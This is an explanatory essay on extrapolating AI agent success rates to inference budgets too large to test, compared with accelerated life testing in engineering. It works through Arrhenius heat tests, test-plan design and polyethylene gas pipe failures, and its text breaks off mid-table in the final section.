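# Predicting AI performance at inference budgets too large to test: lessons from accelerated life testing

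## Predicting results at budgets too large to test

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by repeatedly reasoning in text, running a command and reading the result. The model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and every token costs money. Evaluators therefore set a token budget, the most tokens (input, output and reasoning together) that a model may use on one attempt at a task. Inference compute, or test-time compute, is the computation used to run a model rather than train it. Current agents often solve more tasks with a larger budget, so a success rate applies to a model at a particular budget. Some users can afford budgets far larger than an evaluator could test across a whole set of tasks, so the evaluator has to predict results that nobody has observed.

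Reliability engineers have worked on a similar problem for decades. A manufacturer has to estimate how long a product will last before it has had time to wear out. Engineers usually run an accelerated life test, in which they put products under higher stress to make them fail sooner, then use the results to calculate how long the product would last under normal use.

### Brown's proposal

Noam Brown, a research scientist at OpenAI, discussed the evaluation problem in a June 2026 essay, *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, and in a talk at ICML, a large machine learning conference. In the essay, he asked for curves of performance against compute in place of single scores, and for safety frameworks that account for heavy spending. Brown (2026) noted in *RL for LLMs*, his lecture slides for a Stanford course, that tests for catastrophic misuse usually run on less than $100, while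 a dedicated state could easily spend $10 million on inference.

A direct test at the state's budget would be too expensive. An evaluation with 200 tasks and ten attempts at each needs 2,000 runs, which would cost $200,000 at $100 a run and $20 billion at $10 million a run. Even at $100,000 a run, one hundredth of the state's budget, the evaluation would cost $200 million, and its results would still have to be extrapolated to a budget 100 times larger.

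Evaluators used to raise the budget until the success rate stopped rising, then report that plateau. In the No Priors podcast episode *Why Traditional Benchmarks Fail Modern AI Models* (2026), Brown explained why this no longer works. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, could do little more with $10 million than with $10, so evaluators reached its plateau immediately. Recent models with suitable supporting software can work productively for weeks, and OpenAI releases a new model every two or three months, so the next one is nearly out by the time such a run ends. Brown proposes testing up to an affordable budget, measuring the slope and projecting results at larger budgets. He pointed to British government tests in which success rose without sudden jumps and was still rising at 100 million tokens, and added that there has been little research on such projections.

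He also warns in his slides of a limit to the idea. If an agent can work for a month, the only sure way to learn how it behaves after a month is to run it for a month. The essay gives the period as a year, in the line that the podcast's host, Sarah Guo, recalled to him. This problem is separate from cost, because more money buys more parallel runs but does not make a single long run finish sooner. A success rate projected from short runs also contains no information about behavior that appears only late in a long run.

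Budgets that only a state can afford today may soon be within reach of others. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) estimates that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, based on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. At that rate, a 100-fold drop takes a little under two years. Brown's slides suggest that capabilities that cost $1 million today might cost $100 next year, but this 10,000-fold drop is best read as a possibility for particular tasks.

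### Budgets, curves and straight lines

A trajectory is one continuous attempt by an agent at one task. The success rate is the share of attempts that succeed, and an inference-scaling curve plots this rate against the number of tokens used. The token axis is usually logarithmic, so the step from 100,000 tokens to 1 million is as wide as the step from 1 million to 10 million. Many measured curves look roughly straight on this axis, which means that each tenfold increase in the token budget adds about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. This pattern is called a log-linear trend.

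Suppose an agent solves 20% of a set of tasks with 100,000 tokens each, 35% with 1 million and 50% with 10 million. Each tenfold rise adds 15 points, and the line is

S = 35 + 15 × log₁₀(B / 1,000,000),

where S is the success rate in per cent and B the budget in tokens. Two more steps lead to 80% at 1 billion tokens. The extrapolation ratio, the target budget divided by the largest one tested, is 100.

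A straight line on this kind of chart can mislead readers about cost, because steady gains require exponentially rising spending. In the example, the first 15 points took 900,000 extra tokens per task, and the last 15 points before 80% took 900 million. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* makes this point about the charts OpenAI used to introduce o1, its first reasoning model.

The line also cannot go on for ever, because it passes 100% at about 22 billion tokens. It may bend much earlier. Suppose that 40% of the tasks are beyond the agent at any budget, and that the success rate follows an S-shaped curve towards a ceiling of 60%:

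S = 60 / (1 + e^−(0.42 + 1.15 × log₁₀(B / 1,000,000))).

| Token budget | Straight line | Curve with a 60% ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 20% | 19.5% |
| 1 million | 35% | 36.2% |
| 10 million | 50% | 49.7% |
| 100 million | 65% | 56.3% |
| 1 billion | 80% | 58.8% |

The two formulas differ by at most about one point in the tested range, but by 21 points at 1 billion tokens. With 100 tasks, the sampling error of a 50% score is about five points, so the data could not distinguish between the formulas. That would take at least several thousand tasks. Statisticians call the error from choosing the wrong formula model-form error. More data in the same range may not reveal it, and an error range calculated on the assumption that the line is right would leave it out.

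The right shape depends partly on the task. Brown gave two extreme examples on the podcast. A model that does not remember Abraham Lincoln's date of birth gains almost nothing from thinking for a week. Any solver can finish a sudoku if it keeps trying numbers and checking them, so more compute always helps eventually. Most benchmarks mix tasks from between these extremes, and a smooth average can hide a group of tasks that the model cannot solve at any budget.

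### One long run or separate runs

Evaluators can draw a curve in two ways. The first, which uses fewer tokens, is to run the agent once on each task with a cap of, say, 10 million tokens and record its tokens to success, the number it has used when it first solves the task. These runs supply the whole curve, since the success rate at 1 million tokens is the share of tasks the agent solved within its first million. The second way is to make separate runs at 100,000, 1 million and 10 million tokens, telling the agent its limit each time.

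The two methods may give different results. METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI agents, discussed the difference in a 2026 note on capability metrics. The methods are comparable only if what the agent does at each moment depends on what has already happened and not on what it expects to happen later. A person plans a job differently with a day to do it than with a week, and an agent may do the same. METR advises telling agents both the budget and the scoring rule, though it considers the size of the effect unclear.

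The difference could bias a projection in either direction, and the two errors may not cancel. An agent that expects 10 million tokens may spend the first 100,000 reading files, whereas an agent with only 100,000 would go straight for an answer. The curve from the long run is then too low at its left end and too steep overall, so a line fitted to it will tend to overshoot. But extending that line to 1 billion tokens describes an agent that planned for 10 million and kept going. An agent that knew from the start that it had 1 billion might organise the work better and do better than projected.

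Reading a curve along one run also requires an easy way to check for success at every point. A hacking exercise where the goal is to find a secret string has one, because the string is either right or wrong. When the task is to make a program faster, someone has to go back and measure the intermediate versions.

### Accelerated life testing

Engineers building a communications satellite may have only eight months to test components that have to work for 10 or 15 years (Escobar and Meeker, 2006, *A Review of Accelerated Test Models*). Under normal conditions, almost nothing would fail in that time, and the engineers would learn very little. So they raise an accelerating variable, such as temperature, voltage or rate of use, to make the components fail sooner.

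Acceleration by rate of use is the easiest kind to follow. Suppose a washing-machine bearing has a median life of 12 years at eight loads a week, or about 5,000 loads. At 112 loads a week, the machine runs the same number of loads in roughly 10 months. The acceleration factor (AF) is life under normal use divided by life under the test condition, which here is 112/8 = 14. In general, if T is life in normal use, life on test is T/AF, and the share of units that fail within t months on test equals the share that would fail within AF × t months in normal use. On a logarithmic time axis, the failure curve moves to the left and keeps its shape.

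All this assumes that the bearing wears out after the same number of loads, however quickly they follow one another. But a toaster that gets no time to cool between cycles builds up heat and fails after a different number of cycles, and some parts of copying machines last for more cycles at higher printing rates. Tests that use heat or voltage to speed up damage need stronger assumptions, because the engineer has to know how the rate of damage depends on temperature or voltage. For heat, the standard formula is the Arrhenius model, which comes from chemistry.

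Tests also usually stop before every unit has failed. For a unit still working at the end, the engineer knows only that its life exceeds the length of the test. This is called right-censoring. Statistical methods use these lower limits along with the observed failures.

The choice of formula matters more here than in ordinary curve fitting. Escobar and Meeker warn that a formula without physical backing may fit the test data very well and still give nonsense outside their range. Understanding the failure mode, the physical way in which the product fails, can justify an extrapolation, and so can long experience with similar products. Raising the stress can also create new failure modes. Escobar and Meeker cite a company that made a costly effort to remove a fault that would never have occurred in actual use.

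### The two problems side by side

Much of this vocabulary carries over to AI agents, with tokens in place of time and success in place of failure. Replacing failure with success doesn't change the mathematics.

| Life test | Agent evaluation |
|---|---|
| Time on test | Tokens used |
| Failure of a unit | First success on a task |
| Life of a unit | Tokens to success |
| Unit still working when the test stops | Task still unsolved at the token cap |
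| Share of units failed by a given time | Share of tasks solved within a given budget |
| Failure mode | The way in which the agent solves the task |
| Accelerating variable | No established counterpart |

The row on unfinished units applies to runs that stop at their cap. Such a run shows only that the agent would have needed more tokens than the cap to succeed, if it would ever have succeeded. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), similarly notes that a score is a lower bound if the curve is still rising.

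The analogy with bearings is loose in three ways. Every bearing eventually wears out, but some tasks may stay unsolved at any budget, as in the 60% example. Bearings of one type are nearly alike, whereas the tasks in a benchmark differ enormously, so the curve reflects the mix of tasks as well as the agent's ability. Finally, an agent may know its budget and work differently as a result, which can't happen with a bearing.

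Parallel scaling also needs separate treatment. A budget of 10 million tokens can go into one long trajectory (serial scaling) or ten attempts of 1 million each (parallel scaling). Ten short attempts reveal little about what an agent would do later in a long one, just as testing ten bearings for a year reveals little about wear in the tenth year.

The most important mismatch is in the last row of the table. Raising the token budget makes the test longer but, unlike raising the stress in a life test, doesn't make anything happen sooner. An evaluator who tests to 10 million tokens and projects to 1 billion is like an engineer who watches bearings at their normal eight loads a week for one month and then forecasts the first eight years. Life testers also extrapolate in time, but they generally have data from accelerated failures to base their forecasts on.

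Such a forecast works only if the same process continues beyond the tested range. In *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, Tillman (2026) gave a reason why it might not. A model that learned to reason in training with at most 100,000 tokens per task may improve only up to that budget at test time. He thinks that early reasoning models such as o1 had this limit, and that developers began to train models that improve well past their training range only within the last year, perhaps only in some domains. Outsiders usually do not know how much compute per task the training used, so an evaluator could fit a good straight line without knowing that the limit lay just beyond the last tested point.

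Faster computers would be a true equivalent of the washing-machine test. If the same model produces tokens ten times as fast, a ten-month run takes one month and uses the same number of tokens. This would not lower the price of the tokens, but it would ease Brown's difficulty with year-long runs, provided that the agent did not spend most of the year waiting for other programs or people.

To save tokens, an evaluator would need a way to shorten the path to success without changing how the agent solves the task. Shorter tasks, hints and partly completed starts might do this. Suppose that a hint cuts the tokens to success from 8 million to 800,000, and by about the same factor on every task that the agent can solve both with and without it. The acceleration factor is then 10, and a test with hints and a cap of 10 million tokens would stand in for one without hints and a cap of 100 million.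 For tasks that the agent solves only with the hint, however, the factor of 10 is an assumption. If the hint supplied a necessary idea that the agent could never have found, the true factor is infinite.

Some evidence supports projecting from short tasks to long ones. AISI found that in cyber and software work, the tokens an agent needs rise with the time a skilled person needs. But this compares different tasks. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates spending more because the task is larger from spending more relative to what a human would cost on the same task. A projection from short tasks to long ones has to assume that the long ones are more of the same work. A long task may instead require the agent to keep track of a plan over thousands of steps, which a short task doesn't test.

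Starting the agent partway through a job comes closer to the original task, because the agent does the real final stages. An evaluator could cut a long job into sections and start the agent at the beginning of each. But the agent would then work from a tidy intermediate state that someone else had prepared, without the mistakes and half-forgotten notes it would have accumulated itself, so the test would miss any failures they cause.

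## A heat test on an electronic device: models, error and choice of temperatures

Engineers wanted to know whether an electronic component would meet its failure-rate target through 10,000 and 30,000 hours (almost three and a half years) of use at 10°C. They tested 165 units for 5,000 hours, about seven months, and kept most of them much hotter than 10°C. Escobar and Meeker analyse the results under the name Device-A. ReliaSoft, a software company, lists the individual failure times in *Arrhenius-Lognormal Model*, a page where it checks its program against the two statisticians' 1998 textbook.

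| Temperature | Units tested | Failures within 5,000 hours | First failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10°C | 30 | 0 | none |
| 40°C | 100 | 10 | 1,298 hours |
| 60°C | 20 | 9 | 581 hours |
| 80°C | 15 | 14 | 283 hours |

All 30 units at the normal temperature survived 5,000 hours, but from this an engineer can be 95% confident only that fewer than about one unit in ten fails within that time. The forecast for 30,000 hours has to come from the heated units, so it depends on how much faster the device ages when hot.

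### Converting hot hours into cool hours

In the late nineteenth century, the chemist Svante Arrhenius observed that the rate of a simple chemical reaction rises with temperature in a regular way. If a reaction of this kind causes the failures, the acceleration factor is

AF = exp[(Ea/k)(1/T_use − 1/T_test)].

T_use and T_test are the normal and test temperatures in kelvin (degrees Celsius plus 273.15). Ea is the activation energy in electronvolts (eV), which for a one-step reaction is the minimum energy needed to start the reaction. Boltzmann's constant, k, is 8.617 × 10⁻⁵ eV per kelvin, so 1/k is about 11,605 kelvin per eV.

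Between 80°C and 10°C, the difference in 1/T is 0.00070, and multiplying it by 11,605 gives 8.12. The acceleration factor is therefore e raised to the power 8.12 × Ea. Because Ea is in the exponent, a modest error in it causes a large error in predicted life.

| Test temperature | AF if Ea = 0.5 eV | AF if Ea = 0.63 eV | AF if Ea = 0.8 eV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40°C | 7 | 12 | 23 |
| 60°C | 22 | 48 | 137 |
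| 80°C | 58 | 167 | 665 |

The activation energy estimated from the Device-A data is about 0.63 eV, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.47 to 0.79 eV. Across that interval, one hour at 80°C is equivalent to between 46 and about 610 hours at 10°C.

The estimate from the 40°C units depends much less on the exact activation energy. At 0.63 eV, 30,000 hours at 10°C correspond to about 2,500 hours at 40°C. Two of the 100 units had failed by then, so roughly 2% of devices should fail within 30,000 hours of normal use. The estimate is 8% at 0.47 eV and 1% at 0.79 eV. At 80°C, the equivalent time is only 180 hours, before the first failure in that group, so those units help to estimate the activation energy but give no direct count of early failures.

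In 1991 comments quoted by Escobar and Meeker, Ralph Evans considered acceleration factors of 10 reasonable but thought that much larger ones "tend to be figments of the imagination". By that standard, the 40°C group is just about acceptable and the 80°C group is not.

Failure in a real component may involve several chemical steps, and the Arrhenius formula describes the whole process only if one step controls its speed. Engineers can rarely check this fully, so Escobar and Meeker prefer the term "quasi-activation energy" for the value estimated from a life test.

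### The full model

Counting failures at a single temperature wastes most of the data. The usual analysis combines all the groups in one model, which has a distribution for the lives of individual units and a formula for how that distribution moves with temperature. For Device-A, the distribution is lognormal, meaning that the logarithm of life follows the bell-shaped normal curve. The share of units that fail by time t is

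F(t) = Φ[(ln t − μ)/σ], with μ = β₀ + Ea × 11,605/T.

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and T is the temperature in kelvin. The location μ is the logarithm of the median life and is a linear function of 11,605/T. The spread σ measures how much the lives of units at the same temperature differ. The model assumes σ is the same at every temperature, so heating divides every unit's life by the same factor.

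The fitted values are roughly β₀ = −13.47, Ea = 0.628 and σ = 0.98. They imply median lives of about 1,300 hours at 80°C, 4,500 at 60°C, 18,000 at 40°C and 213,000 at 10°C. The 10°C figure is equivalent to 24 years, but the test lasted seven months. The model predicts 13.7 failures at 80°C, 10.9 at 60°C and 9.5 at 40°C, which agrees reasonably well with the 14, 9 and 10 in the test. At 10°C it predicts 0.002 failures among the 30 units.

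The model predicts that, under normal use, about 0.09% of devices fail within 10,000 hours and 2.3% within 30,000. The second figure has an approximate 95% interval from 0.2% to 12%, so it is still unclear whether the device meets a target of, say, 5%.

#### Learning from units that did not fail

Only 33 of the 135 heated units failed, so the method of fitting has to use the survivors as well. It chooses the values of β₀, Ea and σ under which the observed results are most probable. McGrath and Burke (2025), in *A General Simulation-Based Optimisation Framework for Multipoint Constant-Stress Accelerated Life Tests*, write the quantity to maximise, the censored log-likelihood, as

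ℓ = Σ [δᵢ ln f(tᵢ) + (1 − δᵢ) ln R(tᵢ)].

For a unit that failed, δᵢ is 1 and the sum includes ln f(tᵢ), where f(tᵢ) is the probability density of failure at time tᵢ. For a survivor, δᵢ is 0 and the sum includes ln R(tᵢ), where R(tᵢ) is the probability of lasting at least until tᵢ. A unit still working at 5,000 hours therefore supports parameter values that make survival to 5,000 hours likely, regardless of what would have happened to it later.

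Leaving out the units that survived the test would make the predicted life at 10°C much too short. The ten failures at 40°C have a median of about 3,300 hours, far below the model's 18,000, because they are the ten weakest of 100 units. At 80°C, where nearly every unit failed, the failures have a median of about 1,040 hours. A line through those two medians gives an activation energy of 0.27 eV and an acceleration factor of about 9 between 80°C and 10°C, instead of 167. An evaluator makes the same mistake by averaging the tokens an agent used on solved tasks and ignoring the tasks still unsolved at the cap.

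The survivors at 10°C have almost no influence on the fit. Any plausible set of parameter values makes it nearly certain that all 30 survive for 5,000 hours, so their survival does not help to choose between those sets.

#### When the spread changes

The assumption of constant spread matters most for estimates of early failures. Suppose the median life at 10°C really is 213,000 hours, but σ is 1.2 at that temperature instead of 0.98. The share failing within 30,000 hours rises from 2.3% to 5.1%, and the share failing within 10,000 hours rises sixfold, from 0.09% to 0.54%. The test could not have revealed the difference, because even with the wider spread, only 0.03 failures would be expected among the 30 units at 10°C.

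In some products, the spread of lifetimes changes with stress. In fatigue tests on metals, for example, lifetimes usually vary more at low stress than at high stress. Escobar and Meeker find only weak statistical evidence of this pattern in a set of superalloy data. They still consider it reasonable to let the spread vary with stress, because the pattern is typical of fatigue and assuming a constant spread could overestimate life at low stress.

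#### Voltage and rate of use

Other accelerating variables fit the same framework with a different formula for μ. For voltage, engineers often use the inverse power law, AF = (V_test/V_use)ⁿ. Escobar and Meeker give the example of generator insulation designed for 120 volts per millimetre, with n estimated at 9. Testing at 170 volts per millimetre then shortens life about 23-fold, but the factor would be about 11 if n were 7 and about 46 if n were 11. The law is mainly empirical, and other voltage formulas can fit the same data.

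When a test raises the rate of use, the acceleration factor is the test rate divided by the normal rate, as with the washing-machine bearing. If the number of cycles to failure changes with the rate, engineers may raise this ratio to a power that they estimate from tests at two or more rates.

All these formulas become straight lines on suitable axes. The logarithm of life is linear in 1/T for the Arrhenius model and in the logarithm of voltage for the power law. Extrapolating from test conditions to normal use therefore means extending a straight line, and the extrapolation error has a simple formula.

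### How the error grows with distance

Suppose that every unit fails, so that an engineer has n measured values of log life, yᵢ, at stresses xᵢ. For a heat test, x is 11,605/T. Assume that the true relationship is a straight line with random scatter of standard deviation σ around it. Write x̄ and ȳ for the averages, and Sxx for the sum of (xᵢ − x̄)², which measures how widely the test stresses are spread. The least-squares line predicts, at the normal stress x₀,

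ŷ₀ = ȳ + b(x₀ − x̄), where b = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)yᵢ / Sxx.

The prediction contains an error in the height of the line and an error in its slope. The height ȳ is an average of n values, so its variance is σ²/n. The slope b is a weighted sum of the same values, with weights (xᵢ − x̄)/Sxx. Squaring the weights and adding them up gives a variance of σ²/Sxx. The two errors are uncorrelated because the deviations xᵢ − x̄ sum to zero. The slope's error is multiplied by the distance x₀ − x̄, so its variance is multiplied by the square of that distance. Adding the two parts gives

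Var(ŷ₀) = σ²[1/n + (x₀ − x̄)²/Sxx].

This is the variance of the predicted average log life. The life of one new unit varies by a further σ².

For the 135 heated units of Device-A, x̄ is 36.3 and Sxx is 278, and x₀ at 10°C is 41.0. If all the heated units had failed, 1/n would be 0.007 and the distance term would be 0.080, so more than 90% of the variance would come from uncertainty in the slope. The standard error would be 0.29 on the log scale, and the 95% confidence interval for the median life at 10°C would extend a factor of about 1.8 on either side of the estimate. Because 102 of the heated units survived, the actual standard error is about 0.53 and the factor is about 2.8, which gives an interval from about 75,000 to 600,000 hours.

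Testing more units or spreading the test temperatures further apart narrows this interval. But the formula assumes a straight line, so it leaves out model-form error, such as error from a bend between 40°C and 10°C. *An Overview of Accelerated Life Testing* (Liley, 2015) gives the same warning about the confidence intervals from life tests.

The earlier token-budget example shows how badly this can go wrong. Suppose the true success rate follows the curve with a 60% ceiling, and an evaluator fits a straight line to results at 100,000, 1 million and 10 million tokens. With 1,000 separate tasks at each budget, the standard error of each result is about 1.5 points. The line predicts 80% at 1 billion tokens, and the formula gives a 95% interval of roughly 74% to 87%. The true value is 59%. Ten times as many tasks would shrink the interval to about two points either side of 80%, but the prediction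 would still be about 21 points too high.

#### A line that bent

*A Statistical Perspective on Highly Accelerated Testing* (Thomas, 2015), a report from the US weapons laboratory Sandia, describes an experiment on nylon from parachutes. Bernstein and colleagues aged the nylon at nine temperatures between 37°C and 138°C for up to five and a half years and measured its loss of strength. At the hottest temperatures, the rate of damage followed an Arrhenius line with an activation energy of about 1.0 eV, but below roughly 100°C it followed a much flatter line, with an energy of about 0.25 eV.

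A change of mechanism explains the bend. A reaction with a high activation energy dominates when the material is hot but slows sharply as it cools, and a reaction with a low activation energy then takes over. An engineer who had only the three hottest results would have predicted far too long a life. Bernstein and colleagues described the error as "many orders of magnitude", but the equations of the two lines on their plot imply a smaller error, a factor of about 100 at 37°C and 300 at 25°C.

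The nylon study could show the bend because it included cool temperatures and ran for years. It also measured strength, so the researchers did not have to wait for parachutes to fail. Thomas recommends measuring gradual damage in this way wherever engineers can find a suitable measure. In his own example, researchers aged lithium-ion cells at 40°C, 47.5°C and 55°C and defined failure as a 30% rise in electrical resistance. The fitted model predicted an average life of 12.6 years at 30°C. Resistance rises measurably long before it reaches the limit, so within the first year the researchers could check the model against cells kept at 30°C, the normal temperature, though only over a small part of the predicted life.

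#### Trying other formulas

Where no such check exists, engineers can at least see how much the answer depends on the formula. Escobar and Meeker describe a test of metal springs that stopped at 5 million cycles. The engineers wanted to know how many cycles it would take for 10% of springs to fail when compressed less than in the test. A formula using the logarithm of the compression distance gave an estimate of 900 million cycles, while one using the distance itself gave 84 million. The logarithm fitted the data better, but not by enough to rule out the other version. The engineers also favoured the logarithm because they had seen the same kind of failure in similar materials. For a cautious design, they could use the lower estimate.

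This kind of comparison, called a sensitivity analysis, is probably the most useful supplement to an ordinary confidence interval, but it covers only the formulas someone thought to try.

### Choosing the temperatures

The variance formula also helps engineers design a test. They have to choose the highest temperature, the other temperatures and how many units to test at each.

#### The upper limit

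A higher top temperature produces more failures and a wider spread of x, and both reduce the calculated error. The variance formula therefore gives the lowest error at the oven's maximum temperature, but engineers set a lower limit because the model may no longer hold there. ReliaSoft's *Accelerated Life Test Plans* advises basing that limit on engineering knowledge, preliminary tests or experience with similar products.

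Escobar and Meeker describe two tests whose highest stress levels were too high for predicting life in normal use. In a test of electromagnet insulation at five voltage levels, lifetimes at the highest level did not follow the line through the other four. Insulation engineers attributed this to a build-up of heat that was unimportant at lower voltages, and the analysts dropped the data from that level. In a test of light-emitting diodes, a new failure mode appeared at the highest combination of temperature and current. The engineers at first included those results and obtained physically impossible estimates of life in normal use.

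High stress can also hide a failure mode. Thomas mentions that more stress sometimes prevents a defect in integrated circuits, in which voids grow slowly in the metal connections until a circuit breaks. A high-stress test would then make the product look more reliable than it is, and no odd result at the highest stress level would warn the engineer.

#### Why the optimal plan has two levels

Once the top stress is fixed, an engineer can look for the plan with the smallest error at the normal stress. If the relationship is a straight line, the best plan tests at only two levels, because two points are enough to fit a line and units tested in between add little to the estimate of the slope.

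The split between the two levels follows from the geometry. Let d_L be the distance on the x-axis from the normal stress to the low test stress, and d_H the distance to the high one. The prediction is a weighted combination of the two group averages,

ŷ₀ = (d_H ȳ_L − d_L ȳ_H)/(d_H − d_L).

An error in the low-stress average is multiplied by d_H, and an error in the high-stress average by d_L. Since d_H is larger, the low-stress average has to be more precise. The variance is smallest when the numbers of units are in the ratio d_H to d_L. (For token budgets the rule is awkward, because the budget nearest the target is also the most expensive to test.)

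Computer searches for the best plan give nearly the same split as the simple ratio. McGrath and Burke simulated tests on a stress scale from 0 to 1, with normal use at 0.05. Their best plan tested at 0.2 and 0.9 and put 82 of 100 units at the lower level, where the ratio would put 85. In an example from the statistics program Minitab, a component normally operates at 45°C, and tests can run at 85°C, 105°C and 125°C until every unit fails. The best plan puts 63 units at 85°C, 4 at 105°C and 33 at 125°C. The ratio would put 64 at 85°C, none at 105°C and 36 at 125°C.

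The best low stress would be normal use itself, which needs no extrapolation, but the test is too short for every unit to fail there. In McGrath and Burke's main simulation, 95% of units at a stress of 0.1 outlasted the test, compared with 5% at 0.2, and the search gave 0.2 as the best low stress. When they changed the formula so that all units at 0.1 failed in time, the search gave 0.1.

#### Why engineers use three

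The two-level plan cannot reveal a wrong formula, because a straight line passes exactly through any two averages, even if the true relationship is curved. A third level between the other two provides a check, since its average should lie on the line if the formula is right.

A common rule for three-level plans, which ReliaSoft credits to William Meeker and Gerald Hahn, divides the units among the low, middle and high levels in the ratio 4:2:1. This puts most units near normal use, where few fail and precision matters most to the forecast. According to Liley's summary of their advice, the low level should be as close to normal use as possible, and at least 10% of units should fail at the middle level.

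The variance formula shows roughly how much this protection increases the variance. The table uses McGrath and Burke's stress scale, with a middle level added at 0.55, and is based on the assumption that every unit fails.

| Plan for 100 units | At 0.2 | At 0.55 | At 0.9 | Standard error compared with the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-level optimum | 85 | 0 | 15 | 1.00 |
| 4:2:1 | 57 | 29 | 14 | 1.19 |
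| Equal groups | 33 | 33 | 33 | 1.41 |

A 19% larger standard error is worth accepting for some chance of noticing that the formula is wrong. Equal groups increase the standard error considerably more, and Meeker lists them among the common pitfalls of accelerated testing in a 2013 article.

The 4:2:1 rule is a compromise, not the best plan for any particular curve. McGrath and Burke also simulated a relationship with a bend and fitted a curve to it. The best plan again needed three levels, but with about 72 units at the lowest, 22 in the middle and 6 at the highest, and did measurably better than 4:2:1. An engineer would have to know the shape of the curve in advance to choose that plan.

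Even three temperatures give only a weak check when the extrapolation is long. Device-A had three heated groups, divided roughly 7:1:1. If the true median life at 60°C was 25% above the straight line between 40°C and 80°C, the test could easily have missed the difference, because it had only 20 units and nine failures at 60°C. But a quadratic curve through the three medians would put life at 10°C at about a fifth of the straight line's prediction. A bend too small to detect within the test range can therefore cause more error than the sampling error that the confidence interval describes.

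#### Enough failures at the lowest level

The lowest test temperature is the most valuable for the forecast, but it helps only if some units fail there. Before the test, engineers therefore calculate the expected number of failures by multiplying the number of units by the probability that each fails before the test ends. Ten of Device-A's 100 units at 40°C failed. To expect even five failures in 5,000 hours at 10°C, the engineers would have needed about 80,000 units.

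A planning example from Meeker and Escobar's textbook shows the trade-off. A component normally operates at 50°C, the test can go up to 120°C, and engineers have 300 units and six months. They want to estimate the time by which 10% of components fail at 50°C, which is about eight years under their assumptions. ReliaSoft's *Two Level Optimum Test Plan for One Stress* gives the optimal plan, and ReliaWiki's *Three Level Compromise Test Plan for One Stress* gives the textbook's three-level plan and another calculated by ReliaSoft's software. The expected failures below follow from the planning assumptions.

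| Plan | Temperatures | Units | Expected failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-level optimum | 95, 120°C | 212, 88 | 39, 79 |
| Textbook compromise | 78, 98, 120°C | 156, 60, 84 | 5, 14, 76 |
| Software compromise | 91, 105, 120°C | 159, 60, 81 | 21, 26, 73 |

If the straight-line assumption holds, the software's plan is better than the textbook's because its standard error is slightly smaller, 0.40 against 0.44 on the log scale. But its coolest group is 13 degrees further from normal use, so it tests less of the range in which the formula has to hold. The textbook's plan, however, relies on only about five failures at 78°C.

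The five failures expected at 78°C are also a forecast. To design the test, the engineers had to assume that 0.1% of units fail within six months at 50°C and 90% at 120°C, which implies an activation energy of about 0.73 eV. If the true value were 1.0 eV, with the same 90% failing at 120°C, the expected number of failures at 78°C would drop from five to one. The engineers would then learn very little about the slope from the coolest group. McGrath and Burke note that every optimal plan needs such initial values, which engineers usually take from a pilot test or a similar product.

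In a test of integrated circuits described in ReliaSoft's *Arrhenius-Lognormal Model for Interval Data with Activation Energy*, the lower temperatures were too cool to cause failures in the time available. Engineers tested 50 units at each of five temperatures from 150°C to 300°C. None failed at 150°C, 175°C or 200°C, nine failed at 250°C and 47 failed at 300°C. Only two temperatures produced failures, too few to show whether the line was straight, and the analysis used an activation energy supplied from outside the test.

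## Polyethylene gas pipe: a straight trend that bent after the test ended

American gas companies began to lay plastic pipe in large quantities in the 1960s, before anyone had seen how it aged. By 1982 they had about 215,000 miles of it, more than 85% polyethylene, and by the end of 1996 they had more than 500,000. Manufacturers had rated the pipe's strength by putting samples under pressure for a little over a year, fitting a straight line to the results and extending it tenfold in time. For many of the early materials, the actual trend in strength bent downwards after the period tested. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, set out this history in its special investigation *Brittle-Like Cracking in Plastic Pipe for Gas Service* (1998).

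### Rating a pipe from a year of tests

The strength of a plastic pipe depends on how long it has to carry a load. Walsh's *Elevated Temperature Testing and Validation of Long-Term Performance for Polyethylene Piping Materials* attributes this to the material's viscoelastic response, meaning that it springs back but also deforms slowly under steady stress. A strength rating therefore has to refer to a particular length of time.

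In 1963 an industry group that soon became the Plastics Pipe Institute issued a rating procedure, and in 1969 the standards organisation ASTM published a refined version as D2837. Manufacturers pressurise sample pipes at 73°F (23°C) and record when each one ruptures. They express the load as hoop stress, the pull around the circumference of the pipe wall:

σ = p(d − e)/(2e),

where p is the internal pressure, d the outside diameter and e the wall thickness. Some samples at high stress burst within 10 hours. At the lowest stress, at least one has to last 10,000 hours, or about 14 months.

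The engineers then plot the logarithm of stress against the logarithm of time to rupture and fit a straight line, which means that each tenfold increase in time lowers the strength by the same percentage. They extend the line to 100,000 hours, about 11 years, for an extrapolation ratio of 10, and read off the stress there. A material whose result lies between 1,200 and 1,520 pounds per square inch (psi) gets a rating of 1,250 psi. Under federal rules, the permitted hoop stress is the rating multiplied by a design factor, which was 0.32 at the time of the NTSB investigation, giving 400 psi.

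A material failed the procedure's statistical checks if its results were too scattered or departed from a straight line within the first 10,000 hours, but no check covered the next 90,000 hours.

Predicting the strength at a fixed time makes more sense than predicting the life at a fixed stress, because the line of strength against time is nearly flat. In slides on one modern polyethylene pipe, the University of Alberta calculates that an error of 0.1 megapascals (MPa), less than 1% of the stress, changes a predicted life of 50 years by about 23 years. Likewise, if an inference-scaling curve rises 15 percentage points with each tenfold increase in budget, an error of five points in the success rate changes the budget needed to reach a given rate by a factor of more than two.

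### Ductile bursting and slow cracking

At high stress, a polyethylene pipe stretches, balloons and tears, which engineers call ductile failure. At lower stress, a small crack can start in the wall and grow slowly until gas leaks through, with little or no visible stretching. This is called slow crack growth, and it leaves a narrow slit like a crack in a brittle material.

Each process has its own line on the plot, and the pipe fails by whichever process finishes first. The ductile line falls gently and the cracking line falls steeply. At high stress, the pipe bursts before a crack can get through the wall. The two lines cross at a point engineers call the knee. Below that stress, the crack gets through first, so the pipe's strength follows the steeper line.

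An example in the international standard for plastic pipe, ISO 9080, shows how easily a test can miss it. Department of Standards Malaysia's *Plastics Piping and Ducting Systems* (2004), an identical national edition of the 2003 standard, lists rupture times for 120 samples of an unnamed plastic of the same general type as polyethylene. The analysis puts the knee at these points:

| Temperature | Time at the knee | Hoop stress at the knee |
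|---|---|---|
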